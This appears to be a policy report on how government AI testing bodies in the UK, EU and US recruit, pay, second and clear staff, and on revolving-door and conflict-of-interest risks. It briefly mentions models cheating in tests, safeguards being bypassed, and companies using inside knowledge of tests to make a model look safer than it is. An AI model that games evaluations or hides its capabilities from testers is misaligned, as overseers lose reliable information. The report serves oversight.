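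The institute's directors can write directly to the prime minister. On 29 November they told Burnham, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

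The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee and proposed four principles for governing AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He said his intervention had come from the institute and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, so the letter was one of several influences. An outside scientist could have written a similar warning, but few of them test unreleased models from several rival companies, and fewer still can expect the prime minister to quote them a day later.

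### The autumn of 2026

Two months before the letter, the institute lost its early access to new American models. The White House had asked companies to withhold them until US agencies finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it "highly effective", but conclude that it can no longer count on early access. Only legislation could give it a right to the models.

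The institute's engineers were as skilled as ever during those 17 days, but their work depended on a foreign government and a few foreign companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on testing models before release. It could, for example, do more research on how to verify what AI developers are doing and help British testing companies establish themselves. But they also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and say it should not fund research or lead the public sector's use of AI. These goals conflict, because setting requirements for testing companies would take up the time of the staff who test models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked more bluntly whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

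Parliament has had trouble getting the institute's attention too. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in September that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a recess, when members could not attend. This may have been just poor scheduling, but most members of Parliament cannot interpret an evaluation transcript, so they benefit from the government's experts only if those experts make time to talk to them.

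### Why Brussels hires more slowly

The EU AI Office opened in 2024 and soon had more than 100 legal responsibilities. It hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds that year. According to Transformer, the office's safety unit attracted some impressive people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

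In autumn 2025, however, the safety unit still had no head. The office also had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that job had closed in December 2024. By the end of July 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Pay was one reason for the delays. The office's job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the gap with London salaries. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the European Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from industry.

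The process also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI.

The citizenship rule may hurt recruitment more than either. The European Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers, whereas UK AISI can consider nearly all of them for technical jobs. The Commission is also under pressure to recruit evenly from the 27 member states. Baneth doubts that this is a formal requirement and suspects an unspoken political preference. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that Europe has few people with the right skills. Many of them leave for better-paid jobs in the United States or choose cities with more AI companies than Brussels, such as Paris or London.

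The type of contract also matters. The Commission usually recruits permanent officials through an EU-wide competition. It can hire contract staff more simply, but only for a limited time. The posts it advertised in summer 2026 for the AI Office's safety and compliance units were contract posts. Contract posts are a sensible way to hire quickly, but a specialist who already has to accept lower pay may hesitate to move to Brussels for a temporary job. If she does move, the office may lose her just as she has learned how the companies work.

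Uuk found it hard to understand why the EU was less ambitious than the UK, given that the EU already had a law to enforce. Pay cannot be the whole explanation, since UK AISI also pays far less than industry. UK AISI's freedom to hire foreigners and bypass open competition probably made a large difference, but it also started earlier, had more money and was based in London, where many AI researchers already lived. Two cases are too few to show how much each advantage contributed. At least two people had moved from the AI Office to UK AISI by autumn 2025, and Grosse-Holz had gone the other way, which suggests the two bodies are partly competing for the same small group of people.

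### How many people work on safety at the AI Office?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, because they count different things. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI* that the office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of those in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen gave these numbers to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

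The 36 people Stan counted in the evaluation unit in late July almost certainly belong to the same safety unit. The unit might have lost a few people since Virkkunen's reply, or only one of the two figures might include temporary staff.

Politis reported at the end of July that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people. If 36 to 40 worked on safety, 31 to 35 worked on regulation and compliance. The remaining half of the office does other work, such as supporting AI research and innovation in Europe.

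About 40 more posts should become available in the two units during 2027. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people would now begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts, in which case the article gave too early a start date. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

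### What attracts people besides pay

UK AISI makes a good offer to researchers who mainly want to know how dangerous frontier AI systems are. It promises recruits access to unreleased models from several companies, plenty of computing power and no pressure to ship products. A government evaluator may get to compare unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas an engineer at OpenAI can use only OpenAI's. Evaluators also have opportunities to publish their work and can influence how governments treat the technology.

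Losing access would therefore leave the institute unable to test the newest models and with less to offer the people it wanted to hire. The AI Office's new right to see a model as the developer's own employees do might attract evaluators who have always depended on companies to grant access voluntarily, though the office's powers are too new to have had much effect on recruitment.

Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, and Möller left Google for the AI Office, so governments can recruit some people who could earn much more elsewhere. These recruits probably worry more about the risks of AI than the average engineer. That motivates them, but a body that hires only such people could have a narrow range of opinions about which risks matter most. Governments would benefit from hiring some sceptics too.

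Hiring quickly and flexibly also helps, and it costs a government much less than matching industry salaries. A government can answer applicants within two weeks and consider foreign citizens without a bigger budget.

### What an expert team costs

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI, the US testing centre, would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That was several times the centre's budget.

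IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, based on the ratio of internal spending to salaries at CAISI's parent agency. This gives $351,360, or about $350,000 a post. The assumed salary happens to be almost the same as UK AISI's highest.

One of the centre's tasks is to monitor AI progress and run evaluations continuously. IFP estimated that this would cost $13.7 million a year, and dividing that by the cost of a post gives 39 staff. These staff would have to test American and foreign models and read hundreds of pages of output. The EU AI Office's whole safety unit has about as many people, and it also has to help enforce a law.

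The same calculation applies to the other tasks. The $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards would pay for 70 people. Another $10.2 million would pay for 29 people to share findings and work with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for 10 people to bring outside expertise into government. That brings the total to 148 posts for about $52 million. The remaining $32 million covers managers, support staff, contractors and computing power.

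By IFP's estimates, developing and running evaluations would take 109 people, close to the number of technical staff at UK AISI. This match would be stronger evidence for the estimates if IFP had not compared them with UK AISI's staffing.

IFP acknowledges that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff, who would need special pay arrangements. If the average salary for the monitoring team were $300,000 and the multiplier stayed the same, $13.7 million would pay for 25 people instead of 39. At an average of $1 million, it would pay for only 13, with nothing budgeted for offices, computers or pensions.

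Some of IFP's other assumptions look optimistic too. It expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, which seems unlikely for tests of hacking, given how quickly models improve at it. It also sets aside 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for computing power, or less than $6 million a year. That money could run out quickly if UK AISI is right that the most informative evaluations may be expensive.

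Even so, $84 million is a small sum for a national government. IFP compares it with the price of an F-35 fighter jet. It also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the national budget that the UK spends on its institute. A government that wants a competent testing body can afford one, but it still has to persuade the right people to work there.

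### What headcount leaves out

Journalists and members of parliament favour headcount as a measure because it is easy to find and compare. Staff numbers do limit what a body can do. The AI Office's safety unit has roughly one person for each company that received the European Commission's first requests for information. If ten of the answers are evasive, the unit cannot investigate them all properly at once.

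But two bodies of the same size can differ greatly in technical competence. One may employ mostly lawyers and policy officials, whom a regulator needs but who cannot tell whether a model has cheated in a test. Another may have excellent engineers but too little computing power for them to run a realistic evaluation. A body may also lack leaders. In autumn 2025, the AI Office had more than 125 staff but nobody in charge of its safety unit.

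It would be more informative to know how many of an overseer's staff have built or tested large models, how long they stay and how often their findings lead a developer to change something. One could also test the evaluators by giving them transcripts of an evaluation with a few planted faults, such as a crashed run or an answer left in a set-up file, and counting how many they catch.

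## What do secondees and recruits from industry bring, and what do they cost?

An overseer that cannot hire a specialist permanently may still be able to get one for a year or two, either on secondment from her employer or in a temporary government job before she returns to industry. She brings recent knowledge of how companies work, which permanent officials tend to lose. But she may also own shares in a company she is supposed to check, feel loyal to old colleagues, or hope for a better job afterwards.

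### Who pays and who directs the work

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and certain nonprofits. The federal Office of Personnel Management explains the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The agency and the home employer negotiate how to split the cost and sign an agreement. The agency can pay all, some or none of it, though whoever benefits more should pay more. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by another two.

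The secondee can lead a project for the agency, but she cannot rate or discipline its staff. She has a right to return to her old job or a comparable one. The agency or her home organisation can end the assignment at any time. She must also obey the conflict-of-interest laws that bind federal employees, so she may not work on matters in which she, her family or her home organisation has a financial interest.

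This scheme does not cover companies, so Google could not use it to lend an engineer, but a university could lend a machine-learning professor, which would suit a testing centre well. OPM thinks agencies use the scheme too little, but the government's auditors at GAO found that OPM lacked the data to know how often they use it.

International bodies often borrow staff from governments. A "seconded national expert" at the European Commission stays on her home employer's payroll and receives an allowance from the Commission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses "cost-free experts" paid by their home countries. These arrangements help a body with a small budget get more experts, but rich countries can afford to lend more people, and an expert may find it awkward to reach a conclusion that embarrasses the government paying her.

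A company can also help to pay for placements in government. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025), with Meta as a partner, offered 12-month placements in the UK's technology department and reimbursed employers for up to £85,000 of salary a year. The fellows were to build tools for government, such as AI systems that work offline during a power cut, so Meta's role probably did little harm. An evaluation of Meta's models by fellows it supported would be much harder to trust. The cap is also low for this field. An employer would have to make up the difference for anyone who earned as much as staff at UK AISI's top three levels.

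### The US Tech Force

The largest recent experiment with temporary technical staff is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025. The administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The first cohort was to have 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, on two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The agencies they join employ and pay them.

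Their managers are supposed to come from partner companies, which include OpenAI, Google and xAI. There were 37 partners by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. The managers take unpaid leave or resign, and become full-time federal employees. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) reports that they can return to their old jobs afterwards and do not have to sell their shares.

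Hiring went slowly. By May 2026 only 10 recruits had started work, and three or four company managers were completing their paperwork. The total reached about 60 in June and 500 in November, half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, had to clear up confusion among agencies' personnel staff about which hiring rules applied. Still, 500 people in 11 months is a respectable result, given that the Biden administration's drive to recruit AI specialists hired about 250 in a year.

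Few of these recruits are likely to test frontier models. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, found that the programme's public materials emphasised modernising the government's ageing computer systems. It suggested explicitly adding AI evaluation, partly because such work might attract better applicants. CAISSI could use such applicants. In December 2025, when it was called CAISI, it was advertising for engineers and offering guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits as well as ordinary federal jobs.

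### Keeping company shares in a government job

Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) explains that people who leave a company normally forfeit their unvested shares. An engineer with $2 million in unvested stock who took a government job would therefore forfeit as much as the Tech Force's highest salary pays in ten years.

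A company could let an employee keep her stock while she was on leave to work for the government, but section 209 of the federal criminal code bans outside pay for government work. The Office of Personnel Management argued that stock awarded for earlier work was not payment for government service, and that almost everyone it wanted from industry had some. The Justice Department largely agreed in March 2026. The Office of Government Ethics's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) summarizes the department's view that the vesting of previously earned stock does not in itself break this law.

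That helps an agency that needs its payment system repaired, but it helps an oversight body much less. Another law, section 208, still bars officials from matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a company with which they have arranged a future job. A manager on leave from OpenAI could fix software at the tax agency, but she could not normally evaluate OpenAI's next model. Even testing a rival's model might affect the value of her shares.

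In *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kupor said that he would not dismiss the risk of conflicts of interest, but that some risk was worth taking. As a safeguard, OPM would not let former company employees decide what the government buys. This is sensible for most agencies but less useful for a testing body, which buys little and whose most sensitive decisions are about how dangerous a company's model is.

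Kupor's own investments have also attracted criticism. In *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, CREW, a group that campaigns on government ethics, called for an official investigation. The conflicts are so far only alleged.

### Would a future employer prefer a strict official or a lenient one?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an overseer and the organisations it oversees. According to the "quid pro quo" account, officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. According to the "schooling" account, officials work hard and enforce the rules strictly, because companies pay well for someone who has mastered those rules.

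In both accounts, officials are thinking about their next job, but the accounts differ on what employers reward. A possible drawback of schooling is that officials favour complicated rules because these make their expertise more valuable.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the two accounts on American bank regulators. They used about 34,000 CVs from a professional networking site to trace people's moves between regulators and the private sector, and compared these moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year.

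More officials left for industry when enforcement was strict, and the number joining the regulators rose even more. This fits the schooling account. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left in those periods. But state-level figures cannot show how any one examiner treated the bank that later hired her, and the study describes its test as "admittedly naïve".

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed individuals. They studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution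 and whether she charged the company's chief executive.

In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger ones than their colleagues did. Their cases did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of a charge against the chief executive. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures, presumably because those firms want people who know how to build a strong case. Moving from the middle of the specialisation ranking to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

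Some outcomes were weaker, however, when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Connections are probably most valuable in such places, so this pattern looks more like quid pro quo.

The data also cover only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could have dropped an investigation before it reached court. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in highly publicised cases, which are harder to drop, and found none. But they had no records of investigations that ended without charges.

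*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines the firms that hire former regulators. Its sample included 994 listed financial firms, 31 percent of which had a director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, firm-specific swings in its share price fell by about 7.5 percent of their average. Its borrowing also fell relative to its size.

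These changes did not appear when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or people from agencies that did not regulate them. So firms seem to hire former regulators at least partly for their skill at managing risk. It is less clear that the new executives caused the improvement, because a firm may recruit a former regulator after deciding, or being told, to be more careful.

Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators had taken less action against these firms, or fined them less, in the two years before and after the hire. They concluded that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant", though they could see only public enforcement.

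### Patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them

The best evidence for quid pro quo comes from the US patent office, whose examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners. After about two years, an examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links over a million patent applications to the examiners who handled them, and those examiners to their later employers. Within each specialist unit, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner cannot pick the strongest ones from firms she likes. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

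A study of patent examiners found that those who left for law firms had granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also favored other firms that might have hired them, with grant rates 6.2 to 11 percent higher for firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Later patents cited the patents granted to future employers 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

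Part of this has an innocent explanation. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* points out that a law firm may be more likely to hire an examiner after a good experience with her. But Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring more.

They also looked at where examiners had gone to university, because people often take jobs near their old university. Only examiners who later left the patent office were more generous to firms near theirs. A firm's good experience with one examiner cannot easily explain this.

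None of it proves that anyone made a deal, and the paper stresses that a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern. It is still the most convincing of the four studies on how officials treat future employers, because it links individual decisions to the firms that benefited.

The jobs may explain why patent examiners and SEC lawyers behaved so differently. An SEC lawyer who wins a large case in court shows defence firms how good she is. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that hardly anyone checks, and the law firm involved sees her name on each one. A research review summarised in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also concluded that the revolving door's effects depend on the agency.

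Testing AI models has something in common with both. As the schooling account predicts, an evaluator who finds a reliable way around a new model's safeguards becomes more attractive to AI companies, which employ people to do this work. She then has to report how serious the problem is. If she describes it as moderate rather than severe, the company will know, but few people outside it ever will.

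An evaluator who offends one of the few frontier developers may lose a large share of her best-paid job options, whereas an SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms. Overseers should therefore give most attention to decisions about severity and about whether to recommend a delay. A second evaluator who has not seen the first one's conclusion could rate the same transcripts.

### Recruits who check their old employer

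The four studies mostly concern the jobs officials take next. UK AISI and the EU AI Office have more reason to worry about their staff's previous employers, because some evaluators will be testing models built by former colleagues.

deHaan and colleagues checked whether SEC lawyers who had previously worked at private law firms were tougher or more lenient, and found no consistent difference. But they compared these recruits with other lawyers in general. They did not test whether a recruit went easier on people connected to her own former firm.

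A newer study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee covers SEC staff who review companies' financial statements. Reviewers who had once worked for an accounting firm were less likely to spot errors in statements that firm had audited, according to an author's summary in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. These reviewers had no money at stake and no continuing relationship with the firm. They may have trusted work done the way they had been trained to do it.

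The bias faded as reviewers gained several years of experience at the SEC. This is a reason not to rely on short secondments for sensitive judgements, because a secondee might leave at about the time she became impartial. It also suggests that the European Commission's twelve-month minimum for checking outside experts' past contracts may be too short, because time away from a company may not change someone's outlook as much as time spent working for a regulator.

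A testing body could ask a former Google DeepMind engineer to lead its tests of OpenAI's models and let someone else lead the tests of Google's. It would still want her advice on Google's models, since she may know their weak points better than anyone. She can suggest which tests to run without deciding what the results mean.

### Conflict rules for people from AI companies

The strictest published terms for an AI official may be those Ian Hogarth accepted as UK AISI's chair in June 2023, which are listed in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He held shares in several AI companies and sold those in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. The sale price was calculated as of the day he took office, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He had not sold his stake in Stability AI, but he arranged not to gain from it personally.

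Hogarth could stay a partner at his investment firm, Plural, but had to keep out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He also had to keep out of the institute's purchases from any company in which he had an interest, and he could not share confidential information with his outside businesses.

The date used to set the sale price is the cleverest part of the arrangement, because a chair who kept Anthropic shares would gain from a favourable report, and one who sold them at the market price months later could still gain from whatever had happened in the meantime. But few engineers could afford to do the same. Anthropic's value has multiplied since 2023, and an engineer who has worked there for five years may hold shares worth more than everything else she owns.

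A body that insists on complete divestment will lose some good candidates. If it lets staff keep their shares and relies on recusal, its best people may be unable to work on the most important models. Divestment seems worth the loss for people who judge results, but someone who builds testing software or secures the institute's computers could reasonably keep her shares.

Part-time advisers raise a further problem because they usually keep their other work. The United States allows "special government employees" to serve for up to 130 days a year. In September 2025, a group of Democratic members of Congress asked whether David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had exceeded that limit. *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, argued that the limit mattered even more because Sacks had large investments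 in both fields.

Rules are also needed for people who leave. A cooling-off period bars a former official from certain work for a set time, but often still allows a good deal of other work. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

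When an evaluator leaves an AI testing body for an AI company, her inside knowledge may be a greater danger than her lobbying of former colleagues. She knows which tests the body runs and what it found in rival companies' unreleased models. Her new employer could use her knowledge of the tests to make a model look safer than it is, and her knowledge of the findings to get ahead of its competitors. A ban on meeting former colleagues would not prevent either. A duty of confidentiality that outlasts her employment would help, and so would replacing important test questions when someone leaves.

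A long ban on working for AI companies would protect more of this knowledge, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods can discourage talented people from joining. An engineer who has already taken a large pay cut might well refuse a job that also kept her out of the industry for two years. Inside knowledge about AI models goes out of date quickly, so a ban of a few months might be enough for most staff.

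### When the posting ends

People with temporary posts leave when those posts end, and permanent staff may not stay much longer. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88 percent of American bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The best-educated left soonest, and departures rose during economic booms. AI bodies should expect to lose people fastest when the industry is growing fastest, which is also when they have the most new models to test.

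Short terms also mean more time spent on training. A team of 40 evaluators who each stayed for two years and needed six months to become fully useful would have about ten people still learning at any moment, and would have to recruit 20 a year. If they stayed for four years, only five would be learning and the team would need ten recruits a year. Postings can also end early, even at the top. The Trump administration removed CAISI's director in April 2026.

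LawAI proposes that, for up to three years, people who complete a Tech Force term could apply for permanent federal jobs without competing against the general public. Someone could then return to industry, learn what had changed and come back without repeating the whole hiring process. LawAI also suggests sending some existing officials to companies for a year or two. These officials would return with up-to-date knowledge, and the government would already know that they wanted to work for it.

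## How do security clearances affect who can oversee?

A specialist who has accepted lower pay and sold her shares may still be unable to do part of the job without a security clearance, because some of what an overseer needs to know about frontier models is secret. Getting a clearance can take months, and many foreign researchers do not qualify. Anyone who gets one must keep much of what they learn secret.

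### Which tests need secret knowledge

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to get past a particular difficulty in building a nuclear weapon, and the model gives a confident answer that appears in no textbook. A good physicist without a clearance can tell whether the answer is plausible, but only someone who has seen real weapon designs can tell whether it would work. The question may be secret too, since it shows which step is hard.

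Tests of a model's hacking ability raise the same problem, because intelligence agencies know about software flaws that the public doesn't know about. They may also know that a foreign state is trying to steal a model, but they will tell only people who have a clearance and a reason to know.

CAISI gets much of this knowledge from other agencies. In 2024 it set up a taskforce with partners including the NSA, the Defense Department and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. CAISI's agreements with developers that month also allowed testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

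Much of an AI overseer's work doesn't require classified information. An engineer without a clearance can find out whether a model cheats in tests or whether its safeguards fail.

### What each clearance allows

The UK government's guidance, *National security vetting*, sets out what each British clearance level allows and what officials check. In the United States, one tier of investigation covers both Top Secret and compartmented information, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Compartmented information is intelligence so sensitive that even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate permission to see it.

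| Clearance | What it normally allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| UK Counter-Terrorist Check | Seeing material useful to terrorists, entering some sensitive sites alone | Criminal and Security Service (MI5) records |
| UK Security Check | Regular use of SECRET material, occasional supervised use of TOP SECRET | The same, plus credit and financial history |
| UK Developed Vetting | Regular use of TOP SECRET material | The same, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and her referees |
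| US Secret | Use of Secret material | Mostly records, such as criminal and credit history |
| US Top Secret | Use of Top Secret material | The same, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know her |
| US compartmented access | Use of material from particular intelligence programmes | A Top Secret-level investigation and extra approval, sometimes with a polygraph |

A Developed Vetting interview usually lasts about three hours. According to the guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the officer asks about the applicant's family, money, foreign travel, past drug use and general political views to find anything that could expose her to bribery or blackmail.

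### Who does not qualify

UK AISI can hire foreign engineers, but they do not automatically qualify for a clearance. The Counter-Terrorist Check and Security Check usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting usually requires at least ten. An engineer who moved from Bangalore to London to join the institute could not normally work with secret material for her first two years. Someone who came to Britain for a four-year doctorate would be eligible for a Security Check on graduating but would have to wait another six years for Developed Vetting.

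Nationality and birthplace can also matter. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute advertised a two-year job building tests of AI-enabled cyber attacks, at £45,505 to £51,465 a year. Applicants had to be eligible for Developed Vetting and state their nationality at birth and town of birth. The advert warned that past nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth could restrict eligibility. It also said that time spent in another NATO country could count towards the residence requirement for such jobs, which helps applicants from member countries such as Canada more than those from non-members such as India.

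In the United States, only citizens can normally hold a security clearance, although the government can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to some classified information.

Requiring citizenship for a clearance excludes a good part of the AI field. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. A foreign degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and many of these people will have become Americans. But if half of the 63 percent who first studied abroad were not citizens, the rule would exclude almost a third of the pool, regardless of their records.

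### How long vetting takes

In early 2026, a Top Secret clearance took an average of 148 days and a Secret clearance took 85, compared with government targets of 75 and 40. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, published by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

Reported average times for security clearances leave out the slowest tenth of cases. In spring 2026, including those cases raised the Top Secret-level average for the investigation stage alone from 67 days to 82. The omission matters for AI because a researcher who has lived in three countries and has relatives in a fourth is probably more likely than most to be in that tenth.

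Defence contractors wait longer. Across all cases, they waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, ClearanceJobs reported. Officials spent 97 of the 243 days investigating and 126 evaluating the results.

Older US figures on how long clearances take are unreliable. GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it checked from fiscal year 2024 was wrong, a third of it by at least 20 percent. It also found that much of what the government had published for 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took. Officials say they have since corrected the method.

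The British government does not publish comparable figures. When a member of Parliament asked for average vetting times at each level in November 2025, the minister, Dan Jarvis, answered only that the vetting service was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). In April 2026 he said that detailed figures could harm national security (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). That is hard to believe, because the United States and Australia both publish such figures. The Australian vetting agency, AGSVA, reported in November 2026 that its Negative Vetting 1 clearance, which covers secret material, had taken 70 days over the previous year, which was exactly its target.

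The last detailed British figures are from 2022, when UK Security Vetting's target was 25 days for the two lower levels and 95 for Developed Vetting. In April that year it met the Developed Vetting target in only 7 percent of cases, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). An insider's account in Civil Service World, *Vetting better*, explains that demand had risen by about 60 percent while the service was 32 percent short of staff. Ministers say it has since recovered. HMGCC, a government engineering centre that works with the intelligence agencies, still tells applicants in its *Application process* to expect the highest-level vetting to take four to six months after an initial offer.

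### Nine months of a two-year post

An engineer who started a two-year job like the one at the Turing Institute and then waited nine months for vetting would be unable to do the secret part of her work for 37.5 percent of the contract. Nine months is pessimistic, since *Application Process*, an archived MI5 recruitment page, gives it as the upper limit for recruitment and vetting together. The wait would take up between 17 and 25 percent of the contract at HMGCC's four to six months, and a third at the American contractors' average.

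For shorter posts, the clearance level makes a large difference. In August 2026, the Alan Turing Institute advertised a 12-month AI security job that required eligibility for a Security Check. If the vetting service met its old 25-day target, the recruit would lose less than a tenth of the year. A 197-day wait, like that of an American contractor seeking a Secret clearance, would take more than half.

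An employer can avoid wasting the contract by delaying the start date until the clearance comes through, and British guidance advises applicants not to leave their current job before then. But the overseer's post then stays empty for months, and a good candidate may take another offer. Models also improve in the meantime. By the time the new hire starts, anyone may be able to download an open-weight model as good at hacking as the one she was hired to test.

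Delays like these favour agencies that already have cleared specialists. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities. This understates CAISI's abilities, but the NSA has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clearance rules can therefore affect which body oversees AI, as well as which people it employs.

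### Members of Congress and their aides

Members of the US Congress can see classified information without a clearance because they hold elected office, but their aides need one. Since 2021 each senator has been allowed one personal aide with access to compartmented information, while aides in House members' personal offices have generally been limited to Top Secret. The intelligence and defence committees have more cleared staff, but they share responsibility for AI with committees on commerce and science, whose staff have less reason to hold high clearances.

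Politicians usually rely on aides to judge whether a technical claim makes sense. In July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's new surveillance programmes, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programmes because he was not allowed to consult his staff. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but the executive branch still decides who needs to know them. The White House had restricted this briefing to a handful of members, so even aides with clearances could not have helped him.

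A member who wanted to check the NSA's secret test of hacking ability could be in much the same position. She might learn that a model had scored below the threshold for a "covered frontier model". To judge whether the threshold was sensible, she would want to know how long the model had been allowed to work and whether its software had crashed. If her one cleared aide were an expert on missiles, she would have to ask the agency that designed the test.

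### What cleared experts cannot say

Clearances also limit what experts can publish. In the United States, people with access to compartmented information agree to submit related writing for government review before they publish it, even after they leave. Researchers build their reputations on publications, so someone who spends years on secret tests may have little to show her next employer. UK AISI advertises the chance to publish.

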